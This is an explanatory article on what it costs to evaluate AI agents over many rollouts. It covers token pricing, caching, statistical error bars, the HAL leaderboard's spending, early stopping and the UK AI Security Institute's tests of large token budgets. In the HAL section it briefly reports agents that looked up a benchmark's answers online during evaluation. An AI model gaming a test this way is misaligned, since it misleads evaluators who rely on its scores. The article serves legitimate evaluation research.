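# The cost of evaluating AI models over many rollouts, and why the budget for each rollout is kept low

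## What a rollout costs and how many are needed

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or how often it does something unwanted. Developers run evaluations before releasing a model, government institutes run them to judge risks, and academic groups run them to compare models. They all use much the same procedure. An evaluator gives the model a task, lets it work until it finishes or reaches a limit, and grades the result. The evaluator then repeats the process because language models behave partly at random, so the same model with the same prompt may succeed on one try and fail on the next. One complete run, from the starting prompt to the stopping point, is called a rollout, though researchers also say attempt, run or trajectory.

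Rollouts used to be short, often one answer to one question. HELM, a collection of such tests that Stanford University released in 2022, cost between $85 and about $10,900 per commercial model, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Models now also work on their own for hundreds of steps, and a single rollout of this kind can cost as much as a thousand short answers. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between more rollouts and longer ones. Whether the evaluator can afford long rollouts depends on what each one costs and how many the question needs, both of which the evaluator can estimate.

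### One agent run

SWE-bench Verified is a standard set of 500 real bug reports from open-source software. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) gave five of these bugs to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One was in xarray, a Python library for labelled arrays of data. When a user combined several dimensions of a dataset into one, the library silently converted small integers into a wider format.

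A language model only takes in and produces text, so K3 could not fix anything alone. A small program called mini-swe-agent sent it a description of the bug, ran whatever command the model wrote back (list the files, open this one, change that line), and returned the output. This loop repeated until the model submitted a fix, which automated tests then checked. The program around the model is called the scaffold, the model and scaffold together are an agent, and each pass through the loop is a step.

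Providers charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Tokens the model writes (output) cost several times more than tokens it reads (input). Output includes the hidden "thinking" that many models do before they answer. The per-rollout budget is the most that an evaluator lets one rollout use before stopping it, and it can be set in steps, tokens, hours or dollars.

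Smékal's rollouts were cheap. They averaged 12 cents at the lowest thinking effort and 56 cents at the highest. But there were 2,700 of them, and the way they add up holds for any evaluation:

total cost = tasks × repeats × models × settings × (model tokens + environment + grading)

The evaluation tested 1 model on 5 tasks in 36 settings (12 ways of describing the bug, each at 3 levels of effort), with 15 repeats of each combination. That makes 2,700 rollouts, which cost about a thousand dollars in total, estimated from the averages. A second model would have doubled both the number of rollouts and the cost.

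Model tokens are usually the largest part of a rollout's cost. The environment, which is the computer on which the agent acts, adds little unless the task needs expensive hardware. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists a hosted agent session at $0.08 an hour. Grading with automated tests costs almost nothing. If a second model acts as judge, it has to read the rollout too, and one pass over a 200,000-token transcript at $5 per million tokens adds $1.

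### Why long runs are dear

Between steps the model retains nothing. The scaffold has to send the whole history again each time: the task, every command so far, and every output. Suppose each step adds m tokens. The model reads m tokens at step 1, 2m at step 2, and Tm at step T, so over a run of T steps it reads

m × (1 + 2 + … + T) = m × T(T + 1)/2

tokens. The cost of reading therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. Take 100 steps that add 2,000 tokens each. The final history is only 200,000 tokens long, about the length of a fat novel, but the model has read 2,000 × 5,050 = 10.1 million tokens on the way there.

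Claude Opus 5, one of Anthropic's models, costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added at each step and the rest is command output, the input tokens cost $50.50 and the output tokens cost $1.25. The rollout costs $51.75 in total, nearly all of it for text the model already processed in earlier steps.

Prompt caching removes most of that cost. The provider stores its processing of the history and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. For Opus 5, Anthropic charges $6.25 per million tokens to store text and $0.50 per million to re-read it. With caching, the evaluator pays $1.25 to store 200,000 tokens once, $4.95 to re-read 9.9 million, and still $1.25 for the model's output. The total is $7.45, a seventh of the uncached price.

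The same hypothetical run gives a less obvious result on other current models. Prices for the newest Claude come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, and prices for OpenAI's model come from the *GPT-6 Astra* page. The figure for Fable 5.2 assumes Anthropic's usual 25% surcharge for storing text.

| Model | Input / cached / output, $ per million tokens | 100 steps without caching | 100 steps with caching |
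|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 / 0.50 / 25 | $51.75 | $7.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 / 0.20 / 20 | $41.40 | $3.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 / 0.20 / 40 | $82.80 | $5.98 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 / 1.00 / 50 | $103.50 | $14.90 |

The cached run costs a fifth less on Fable 5.2 than on Opus 5, even though Fable 5.2 has a higher headline price. The cost of a long agent run depends mainly on the price of cached input, which people quote less often than other prices.

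At the standard rate, cached text expires after five minutes. If the agent runs a program that takes ten minutes, the evaluator pays to store the entire history again, which at step 100 costs $1.25 instead of the ten cents for a cache read. Anthropic also halves its prices for requests that can wait in a batch, but this discount is mostly unavailable to agents. It suits evaluations made of single answers, whereas an agent needs each reply before it can take the next step. Anthropic's hosted agent sessions do not get the discount either.

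Caching makes re-reading cheaper, but the number of tokens read still grows faster than the number of steps. If the run doubles to 200 steps, the model reads 40.2 million tokens, and the cached price on Opus 5 more than triples, from $7.45 to $24.90. (Without caching it would be about $204.) Compaction slows this growth by having the scaffold replace the older part of the history with a summary. If it did so every 50 steps and the summaries were short, the model would read about 2.55 million tokens in each 50-step stretch, or about 10 million over the 200-step run, but the agent would lose whatever the summaries left out.

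Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single question about code. Input tokens accounted for most of the cost, even with caching. The share of input is similar in quite different work. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on construction companies' finances, about 97% of tokens were input. There, 200 short rollouts together used 9.9 million input tokens, about as many as the one 100-step run above. They would cost $57 at the uncached prices of Claude Opus 4.8, or 28 cents each.

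In Smékal's runs, output was only 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost. The agents read 96.3% of their input from the cache, so re-reading cost little and output was the main expense. Bai and colleagues found a different split, but the two results are compatible because the split depends on the length of the run, the token prices and the caching. When caching is good and runs are short, trimming the prompt saves little money, so it helps more to have the agent write less and take fewer steps.

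### The same task at different prices

So far we have assumed the number of steps. In practice nobody knows it beforehand, and it varies between models and even between runs of the same model.

In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether list prices predict what users actually pay. They ran eight models on the same sets of tasks and compared every pair of models on every set. In the first version, from March 2026, which had nine sets of questions and no agent tasks, the model with the lower list price cost more in 21.8% of comparisons. In the revised version, which has twelve sets, including agent tasks, the share is 32%. The Wall Street Journal covered this study of over 6,800 tasks in an article that Hindustan Times carried as *Spending on AI Is Becoming Almost Impossible for Businesses to Budget*.

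The main cause was variation in the number of thinking tokens. On one problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, GPT-5.2 used around 500 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used more than 11,000, and both got the right answer. With agents, the number of steps also varied between models, by up to a factor of ten.

The study's most quoted figure is a reversal in which the "cheaper" model cost 28 times as much. It deserves some suspicion because it compares Gemini 3 Flash, which always thinks, to Claude Haiku 4.5 with extended thinking switched off. On the same questions, the cost difference between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, both thinking, was about sixfold. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) makes the related criticism that Chen and colleagues ran each model at a single reasoning setting, so their comparison is between configured models and mixes differences in provider, price and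 reasoning mode. This hardly matters for an evaluator's budget, since the evaluator pays for a configured model anyway.

The variation within one model is more relevant here. Chen and colleagues ran each of three models six times on every AIME problem. For a given model and problem, the longest run used on average 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest, and 9.7 times as many in the worst case. These were plain questions with no tools, so the runs differed only by chance.

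For agents, Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, with differences of up to thirtyfold in extreme cases. Smékal found a smaller spread: identical runs typically differed from their average by a factor of about 1.34, and rewording the task did not narrow it. But most of Smékal's tasks were easy for K3, which solved four of the five bugs at least 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues saw the widest spread on the most expensive problems. Models also generally used more tokens on problems that all eight of them failed than on problems that all eight solved, and for Kimi-K2 the difference was about two million tokens. Models seem to be bad at detecting that they are stuck. Smékal's smaller spread therefore probably does not carry over to hard tasks, which are the ones that evaluators of strong models care about.

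Ordinary variation in cost between rollouts mostly doesn't affect the total. If the cost of a rollout has a standard deviation of 29% of its mean, which is what Chen and colleagues measured for thinking tokens, the average over 100 rollouts has a standard error of about 3%. A Google spokeswoman likewise told the Journal that fluctuations average out over many tasks. But a few runaway rollouts in a thousand can add a good deal to the bill. The Journal describes one prompt on which Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 85 steps for about $1, while the supposedly cheaper Gemini 3 Flash took nearly 1,000 steps, cost $14, and failed. The newspaper acknowledges that this may have been an anomaly.

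This is why evaluators set caps. With a cap, they know before starting that the total bill can't exceed the number of rollouts times the cap. A cap also cuts off the later steps, which are the most expensive. In the 100-step example, the last 50 steps account for three quarters of all the tokens read. If the cached rollout on Opus 5 stops at step 50, it costs at most $2.48 instead of $7.45, so the price of one 100-step rollout covers three 50-step rollouts.

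Some evidence suggests that little is lost by cutting rollouts short. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each problem by cost and found that success rose a little from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agent more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. This doesn't establish a general rule, because runs are often long when the agent gets stuck, and they provide little evidence about how a larger budget would affect a task that really needs many steps. A cap that is too low also causes some rollouts that were on track to succeed to be counted as failures.

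A trial run is a better guide to setting the budget for a rollout than the agent's own forecast. The models that Bai and colleagues tested underestimated their own consumption, and their forecasts had a correlation of 0.39 at best with actual consumption. Smékal used a single run costing 11 cents to predict what a new task would cost under every other wording and level of effort. The typical error was 36%, compared with 161% without a trial run. To cover the actual cost in nine cases out of ten, an evaluator would have to budget 1.9 times the trial-run prediction.

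### How many rollouts a question needs

High prices can limit how many rollouts a study runs. *TraceBench* (Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, 2026) asked agents to work out which property of a simulated mechanical system, such as gravity or friction, had changed partway through a recording. One agent cost an average of $5.20 to $8.60 per rollout, depending on the condition, and another cost $1.30 to $1.80. Each agent ran 60 rollouts, 15 per condition. The paper lists the small number of repeats as a limitation and attributes it to cost.

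How many would have been enough depends on the question. Suppose a model succeeds at a true rate p, and the evaluator runs n independent rollouts and counts successes. The measured rate will typically miss the true one by the standard error,

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side will contain the true rate about 95% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urges evaluators to print this number beside every score. With p at 50%, 100 rollouts give a standard error of 5 points, so the interval is about 10 points either way. A thousand rollouts bring it down to 3 points, and ten thousand to 1. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times the rollouts.

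Comparing two models is harder because both scores are uncertain. Each model needs about 2,100 rollouts on independently chosen tasks for a 3-point gap near 50% to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Running both models on the same tasks reduces the noise in the difference between their scores, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both. In one of Miller's worked examples, this removes a third of the variance (the square of the standard error) at no extra cost.

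For rare failures the formula breaks down. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 rollouts, the measured rate is zero and so is the standard error, which would mean perfect certainty. A better approach starts from the chance of seeing no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ. Set it to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If n rollouts produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Bounding the rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 rollouts without a failure, and bounding it below one in a million takes about three million. Measuring a rare failure rate takes far more rollouts than bounding it. If failures happen once in a thousand rollouts, an evaluator who wants a standard error of a tenth of that rate needs about 100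 failures, which takes about 100,000 rollouts.

### More repeats or more tasks

All of these formulas assume independent rollouts, and ten repeats of one task are not ten independent looks at a model's ability. Miller treats the tasks in an evaluation as a sample from a much larger pool of tasks that might have been in it. A score can then be off for two reasons. The model may have been lucky on the day, or the evaluator may happen to have picked easy tasks. With n tasks and K repeats of each, the variance of the average score is

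(variance between tasks + variance between repeats / K) / n

Repeating tasks reduces only the random variation between runs of the same task. Miller works through a case in which the success rates of tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so the variance between tasks is 1/12 and the average variance between repeats is 1/6. With 100 tasks run once each, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Running each task four times lowers it to 3.5 points, and no number of repeats can lower it below 2.9. Using the same 400 rollouts to run 400 different tasks once each gives a standard error of 2.5 points, which is lower than any number of repeats on the original 100 tasks could achieve.

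Real agents' scores also vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 rollouts and 25.58 billion tokens. The gap between an agent's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, which is more than many of the improvements that papers report from a single run. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across its ten runs.

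The formula for the standard error gives 2.1 points for that agent. The 1.5 is lower because all ten runs used the same 500 tasks, so it reflects only luck between repeats. Subtracting the square of 1.5 from the square of 2.1 shows that about half of the total variance comes from the choice of tasks. Averaging all ten runs therefore reduces the error only from 2.1 points to about 1.6, for ten times the money. Running 5,000 different tasks once each would reduce it to 0.7. For a stronger agent in the same study, built on Devstral-2, the tasks account for roughly three quarters of the variance, so repeats would help even less. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues want evaluators to report this share routinely as the intraclass correlation coefficient.

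Pooling repeated rollouts of the same tasks as if they were independent understates the standard error. In Miller's example, an evaluator who ran 100 tasks ten times each and treated them as 1,000 independent results would report a standard error of 1.6 points when the real one is 3.2. Treating similar tasks as independent has the same effect. MGSM, a mathematics test, consists of 250 problems, each in ten languages, and Miller found that the standard error rose from 0.9 points to 1.6 once the calculation accounted for the link between versions of the same problem.

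Evaluators still need repeated runs if they turn off the model's randomness by setting its temperature to zero. When Bjarnason and colleagues tried this, scores continued to vary from run to run because the software and hardware that run the models introduce differences. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview's success rate also fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against using temperature zero because it changes the behaviour that the evaluator is trying to measure.

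Repeats are still useful in some cases. Sometimes the question is about a particular task, such as whether a model can break into one specific network, so the results don't need to generalize to a larger pool of tasks. The formula also leaves out the work of writing new tasks. An expert can take days to write a good task for an agent, so the evaluator may have only a few dozen, and any further rollouts then have to be repeats.

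### The bill at scale

The four prices in the table cover most of the range. A short answer on Opus 5, with 1,000 tokens read and 200 written, costs one cent. The cheaper TraceBench agent cost a little under $2 per rollout, and the 100-step run with caching costs a little under $10. The 200-step run without caching costs about $200. The last column applies the rule of three.

| Rollouts | at $0.01 | at $2 | at $10 | at $200 | Failure rate ruled out if none fails |
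|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 | above 3 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $200,000 | $1 million | $20 million | above 3 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $2 million | $10 million | $200 million | above 3 in 1,000,000 |

A budget of $200,000 buys a thousand rollouts at $200 each or a hundred thousand at $2 each. A thousand rollouts are enough to measure a success rate to within about 3 percentage points, if each is on a different task. A hundred thousand can rule out a failure that happens more than three times in a hundred thousand rollouts.

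## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: 21,730 agent rollouts for $40,000

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent rollouts for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. The Princeton-led team wanted to compare AI agents on equal terms. Published results did not allow this because developers tested different models on different benchmarks (sets of tasks with a fixed method of grading), used different scaffolds, and seldom said what the runs had cost.

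The leaderboard, HAL for short, covers nine benchmarks in web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service. In GAIA, for example, an agent answers questions by searching the web and reasoning over what it finds. In Online Mind2Web, it operates websites, for instance by setting the filters in an online shop. The benchmarks contain 1,117 tasks. Nine models attempted them, three of the models at two levels of reasoning effort. The models on each benchmark used the same one or two scaffolds. Most combinations of model, scaffold and task ran once.

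Rollouts don't depend on one another, so the group ran them in parallel on hundreds of rented virtual machines. This cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours, but it didn't reduce the number of tokens used.

The software that started the machines also logged every model call. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs and found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online. They also found that a scaffold for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, included actual test tasks in its built-in examples. The group had already paid for the rollouts that used this scaffold and had to discard them. Reading the logs of a small trial run might have caught the problem for a few dollars.

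### What one pass costs

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collected the leaderboard's cost records for 242 passes, in each of which one agent attempted every task in a benchmark. The passes cost about $46,000 in total, more than the original $40,000 because the project had added runs since then.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost of a pass | Highest cost of a pass | Median cost of a rollout |
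|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | $3.26 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | $66 | $510 | $1.47 |
| SciCode | 65 | $67 | $625 | $1.03 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | $0.92 |
| GAIA | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | $0.85 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | $22 | $180 | $0.44 |
| USACO | 307 | $56 | $276 | $0.18 |

Within a benchmark, the cost of a rollout varies with the model's price and the scaffold's design. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents. A rollout on SWE-bench Verified Mini could therefore cost 8 cents or $32.

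Spending more on a run often didn't improve the score. The most expensive pass on GAIA, with OpenAI's o3, solved 28.5% of the tasks, while another agent solved 57.6% for $1,686, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. The best GAIA score on the website of Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* is now 74.5%, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached for $178. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in one scaffold solved 42% of tasks for $171, and Claude Sonnet 4 in another solved 40% for $1,577, about nine times as much. With 300 tasks, a two-point gap is well within chance. On eight of the nine benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found a cheaper agent that did at least as well as the most expensive one.

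The GAIA maximum of $2,829 doesn't include any caching discount, so a well-cached run could have cost much less. Even so, the group left out Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about $20,000, half of what they spent on everything else.

Newer models have not made a pass through a benchmark much cheaper. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists costs from June 2026 for three frontier models run in the same scaffold. One pass through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935, or $1.43 to $1.87 per rollout. A pass through GAIA cost $122 with GPT-5.5 and $1,305 with Claude 5.

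### Does more reasoning help?

According to the HAL paper's summary, higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. The detailed result is weaker. Kapoor and colleagues compared high reasoning with low or no reasoning in four models, across scaffolds and benchmarks, and accuracy with high reasoning was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons.

If extra reasoning made no difference, about half of the comparisons would come out lower by chance, and ties would push the count above 18. Several of the benchmarks also have only about 50 tasks, so a single score near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points. The result is therefore good evidence that more reasoning did not reliably help these agents, but poor evidence that it harmed them.

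This result is even weaker evidence about larger budgets. Three of the four models were Claude models, and for them "high" meant an allowance of 4,096 reasoning tokens (about 3,000 words), which is small compared with the hundreds of thousands of tokens an agent often uses in a rollout. Reasoning effort is also a separate setting from the per-rollout budget. If the total is capped, thinking longer at each step can leave the agent with fewer steps.

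On six of the nine benchmarks, agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate. This evidence is also inconclusive, because it compares different models, and the stronger ones may use more tokens. The UK AI Security Institute ran a more direct test by giving the same model a larger total budget, and found gains.

### Eight runs instead of one

Running everything eight times would have increased HAL's rollouts from 21,730 to about 174,000 and its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. For ranking agents, the extra money would usually be better spent on new tasks. But repeated runs help measure how much an agent's results vary, which matters to a company that lets an agent handle refunds and cares whether it gets the same request right every time.

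Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, the paper that introduced TAU-bench, proposed a measure for this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k rollouts succeeds, so it rises as k grows. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed, and it falls. If an evaluator runs a task n times and c of the rollouts succeed, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k rollouts out of n. The evaluator then averages over tasks. Estimating pass^8 takes at least eight rollouts per task, whatever the number of tasks.

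In the benchmark's retail section, an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded about 61% of the time on a single run and about 25% of the time in all eight runs. The eight-run rate would have been about 2% (0.61⁸) if every task had a 61% chance of success on each run, and 61% if the agent had always solved the same 61% of tasks and always failed the rest. The agent was therefore dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, which can't be seen from a single run per task.

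Members of the Princeton team took this further in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which defines twelve measures of reliability. To measure consistency of outcome, they run each task K times, record the share p of successes, and average (2p − 1)² over tasks. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others scores 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task scores close to 0, although both have 50% accuracy.

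This measure needs a fair number of repeats. With K runs, the coin-flipping agent gets an expected score of 1/K rather than 0, because a short series of coin flips is often lopsided by chance. Its expected score is a perfect 1 with one run, 0.2 with five and 0.125 with eight. Other measures need further rollouts with failing tools, rearranged data or reworded instructions. After testing 15 models on two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues concluded that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

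HAL has since stopped adding new models so that the team can concentrate on measuring reliability. The website lists 26,597 rollouts. Its top entries are models from 2025, so the leaderboard no longer helps anyone choose between current models. Measuring reliability doesn't require repeating all of HAL. At the median prices above, running an agent through TAU-bench Airline eight times costs about $176, and running it through GAIA eight times costs about $1,120.

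### Fewer tasks

Evaluators can also free up budget for repeated runs by dropping tasks. This works well for benchmarks made up of single questions. On HELM, researchers cut computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. Others replaced the 14,000 questions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 100 selected questions and estimated scores with an error of about 2%.

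Ndzomga's method for agents keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. A task that every agent solves, or every agent fails, doesn't help distinguish between them. In a standard model of test-taking, the information a task gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of solving it, and this is largest when p is 50%.

The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which cut the cost by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. (*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* rounds this to 2 to 3.5.) The rank correlation with the full benchmark, where 1 means an identical order, averaged 0.94 and was never below 0.87. With random subsets of the same size, the correlation sometimes fell to 0.54. For a typical agent, the filter saves about $447 out of roughly $800.

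Agent benchmarks shrink much less than benchmarks like MMLU for several reasons. MMLU can lose 99% of its questions and still have 100 left, but a 50-task benchmark is too small for a hundredfold cut. SWE-bench Verified Mini is already a tenth the size of the original benchmark. An agent task's outcome is also noisier than the answer to one question because the task involves many steps, and the scaffold adds differences that a subset chosen on old agents may miss. Even after a cut, each remaining task still incurs the cost of a full rollout.

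The method has other limits. It preserves the order of agents but not their scores, so an evaluator can't use it to determine whether a model has crossed an absolute threshold of ability. Other agents must first complete five to fifteen full runs of the benchmark. The method failed on SciCode, where only four of the 65 tasks were of medium difficulty. A sudden jump in capability can also make the chosen tasks easy. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark again after such a jump, which could be necessary often because models are improving so quickly.

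*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the leaderboard's data, and its results suggest spending money on more scaffolds rather than more tasks. It measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. Reliability was at least 0.93 on every benchmark for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for models compared across scaffolds. Even unlimited similar tasks would raise the figures for models by at most 0.10, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having tried only two or three scaffolds.

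Using a wider variety of benchmarks helps more. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a balanced selection costing about $19,000 could match the full set of runs, which cost over $47,000. Running 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of 0.71. These figures are projections from a statistical model, and many AI models with neighbouring ranks remain hard to tell apart.

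### Stopping when the result is clear

*EarlyEval* (Shi et al., September 2026) cuts the cost of each rollout instead. In one of its examples, an agent fixed a bug at step 23, then spent the next 22 steps testing a fix that was already right. Agents that are going to fail are often easy to spot too, since they may repeat the same edit and get the same error message.

The method trains two small statistical models on rollouts that other agents have already completed on the same benchmark. One model predicts success and the other predicts failure. They use signs such as how often the agent has repeated an action, when it first ran a test, and which errors have appeared. If the benchmark supplies a correct solution, they also compare the agent's changes with it. After every step of a new rollout, each model estimates the probability of the outcome it predicts. If either probability passes a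 set threshold, the evaluator stops the rollout and records that outcome.

Shi and colleagues tested this on more than 21,000 past rollouts from three benchmarks, leaving one agent out of the training data each time. On SWE-bench Verified, with a threshold of 95%, the method stopped about 35% of rollouts early and predicted 95% of those correctly. It saved 26% of steps and 33% of input tokens, and changed the agents' scores by 1.1 percentage points on average. On Toolathlon, a test of tool use, it saved 23% of steps and 44% of input tokens. Across the benchmarks, the rank correlation with full runs was between 0.96 and 0.99.

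Lowering the threshold to 75% raises the saving on SWE-bench Verified to 63% of steps, but it also raises the average error in an agent's score to 4.1 points.

The errors can lower the best agents' scores the most. The success model worked well only on SWE-bench Verified, so Shi and colleagues used the failure model alone to rank agents on the other benchmarks. This can turn a success into a failure but never the reverse, so agents with more successes have more to lose. In one test on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, scores fell by 2.0 points on average, but an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.6. The method would be particularly risky for finding a capability ceiling, because the interesting rollouts may be those that look hopeless and then recover.

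Shi and colleagues recommend early stopping for routine comparisons during development, and complete runs for published scores. Early stopping can be combined with choosing fewer tasks, but the savings may not fully multiply, because the outcomes of tasks of middling difficulty are probably also the hardest to predict.

### A study cut to fit its budget

Most research groups limit costs more crudely. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) stopped every rollout at 80 steps or $1.50. They had three inexpensive models improve their own scaffolds for eight programming languages by studying failed rollouts and rewriting their instructions.

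The whole study cost $3,667 for 15,054 rollouts, about 24 cents each. If every rollout had reached the $1.50 limit, the study would have cost about $22,600, six times as much, but the average rollout ended after 41 steps.

The most expensive extension was testing a scaffold developed for one language on another. Eight languages make 56 such pairs, and the number grows roughly with the square of the number of languages. Yang and colleagues reported 20 pairs, from five languages. These cost $1,088, so all 56 would have cost about $3,000 and raised the total bill by half. They also had other reasons to leave out some languages. In Python, for instance, the improved scaffolds had produced no gain to carry over.

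The limits affected the results. Of the 4,582 failed rollouts that the group diagnosed, 11.5% had hit one. Every scaffold faced the same limits, so the comparison between them is fair at that budget but may not hold at a larger one. In Go, where rollouts hit the limits more often, one model had partly learned to work within them and added a rule to its scaffold about reading files sparingly.

Yang and colleagues also ran the improvement process only once for each language and model, and left out rival methods for lack of computing budget. They did not test whether spending the same money on extra rollouts would have worked as well as improving the scaffold, and they consider this the most informative gap.

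### Who can afford this

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, by the EvalEval Coalition of evaluation researchers, argues that such compromises have become an accountability problem. Universities, government institutes and journalists are now limited by money before technical ability. One pass through GAIA can cost more than a doctoral student's yearly travel budget, and benchmarks that need GPUs can cost thousands of dollars per pass. If only the leading AI companies can pay to test the strongest models repeatedly, those companies end up evaluating their own models.

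HAL gives this argument some support, because OpenAI and Google, whose models appear on the leaderboard, supplied credits towards its costs. But Yang and colleagues answered a substantial question for less than $4,000, on one computer without a GPU, and many agents can complete a HAL benchmark for under $200. Outsiders are priced out mainly when they need the most expensive models, many repeats or very long rollouts.

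The coalition proposes sharing results so that people don't pay several times for the same runs. Its project Every Eval Ever offers a common format for evaluation logs, with software that converts the output of popular testing tools into that format. The coalition claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the compression methods combined. It gives no calculation, but shared logs are clearly useful, since Ndzomga, Hardy and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues all built their methods on rollouts that other people had paid for and published.

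Published logs can leak a benchmark's answers into the training data of later models, so HAL encrypts its logs to keep automated collectors from reading them. A new model has no logs to reuse, so somebody still has to pay for its first runs.

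## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of larger token budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most advanced models, often before their release. To find out what a model gains from a larger budget, AISI allowed up to 50 or 100 million tokens per rollout and recorded the point at which each success came.

### How a cap hides successes

A rollout that reaches its cap counts as a failure, even if the model was ten steps from the answer. A larger budget could turn some of those failures into successes, and it can't undo a success if the rollout ends at the first correct answer. The score under a cap is therefore a lower bound on what the same model and scaffold would achieve with more tokens.

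To see how far the score might fall short, the evaluator notes how many tokens each successful rollout had used when it succeeded. For any budget t up to the cap,

S(t) = (rollouts that succeeded within t tokens) / (all rollouts)

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 rollouts under a cap of 10 million tokens. Twenty succeed within the first million, 12 more by 3 million, and 8 more by 10 million. The score is 40%, but the evaluator also knows that it would have been 20% under a cap of 1 million and 32% under a cap of 3 million. Since the success rate was still rising at 10 million tokens, more rollouts would probably have succeeded under a cap of 30 million. If the rate had stayed at 32% from 3 million tokens onwards, the budget beyond that point would have looked useless.

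One set of rollouts under a high cap thus gives the results for every lower cap without more runs. This assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under the lower cap, which may be false if it knows its budget and paces itself. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) avoided this problem when testing security agents under spending limits by hiding the limits from them.

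### Fifty million tokens per rollout

Evaluators used to have good reason to keep budgets low. Older models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly raised the bill. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gave evidence that this had changed for cybersecurity tasks. AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private tasks. AISI capped runs at 50 million tokens, and Irregular capped them at 1,000 turns (steps). Both used compaction because no model could hold so long a history at once.

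The newer models made use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget B, which means that each doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

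S(B) ≈ a + b × log₂(B)

Here b is the gain in success rate from each doubling of the token budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Going from 2 to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so b is about 5.4 percentage points. Gaining the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. The formula must eventually fail because a success rate can't exceed 100%, but within the tested range it implies that each further gain of b points takes twice as many additional tokens as the last.

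Single rollouts were still affordable. At the 50-million-token cap, AISI paid about $10 per rollout on average and under $60 at most. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to $20 for medium tasks and most of the hard ones, and approached $100 for a few of the hardest.

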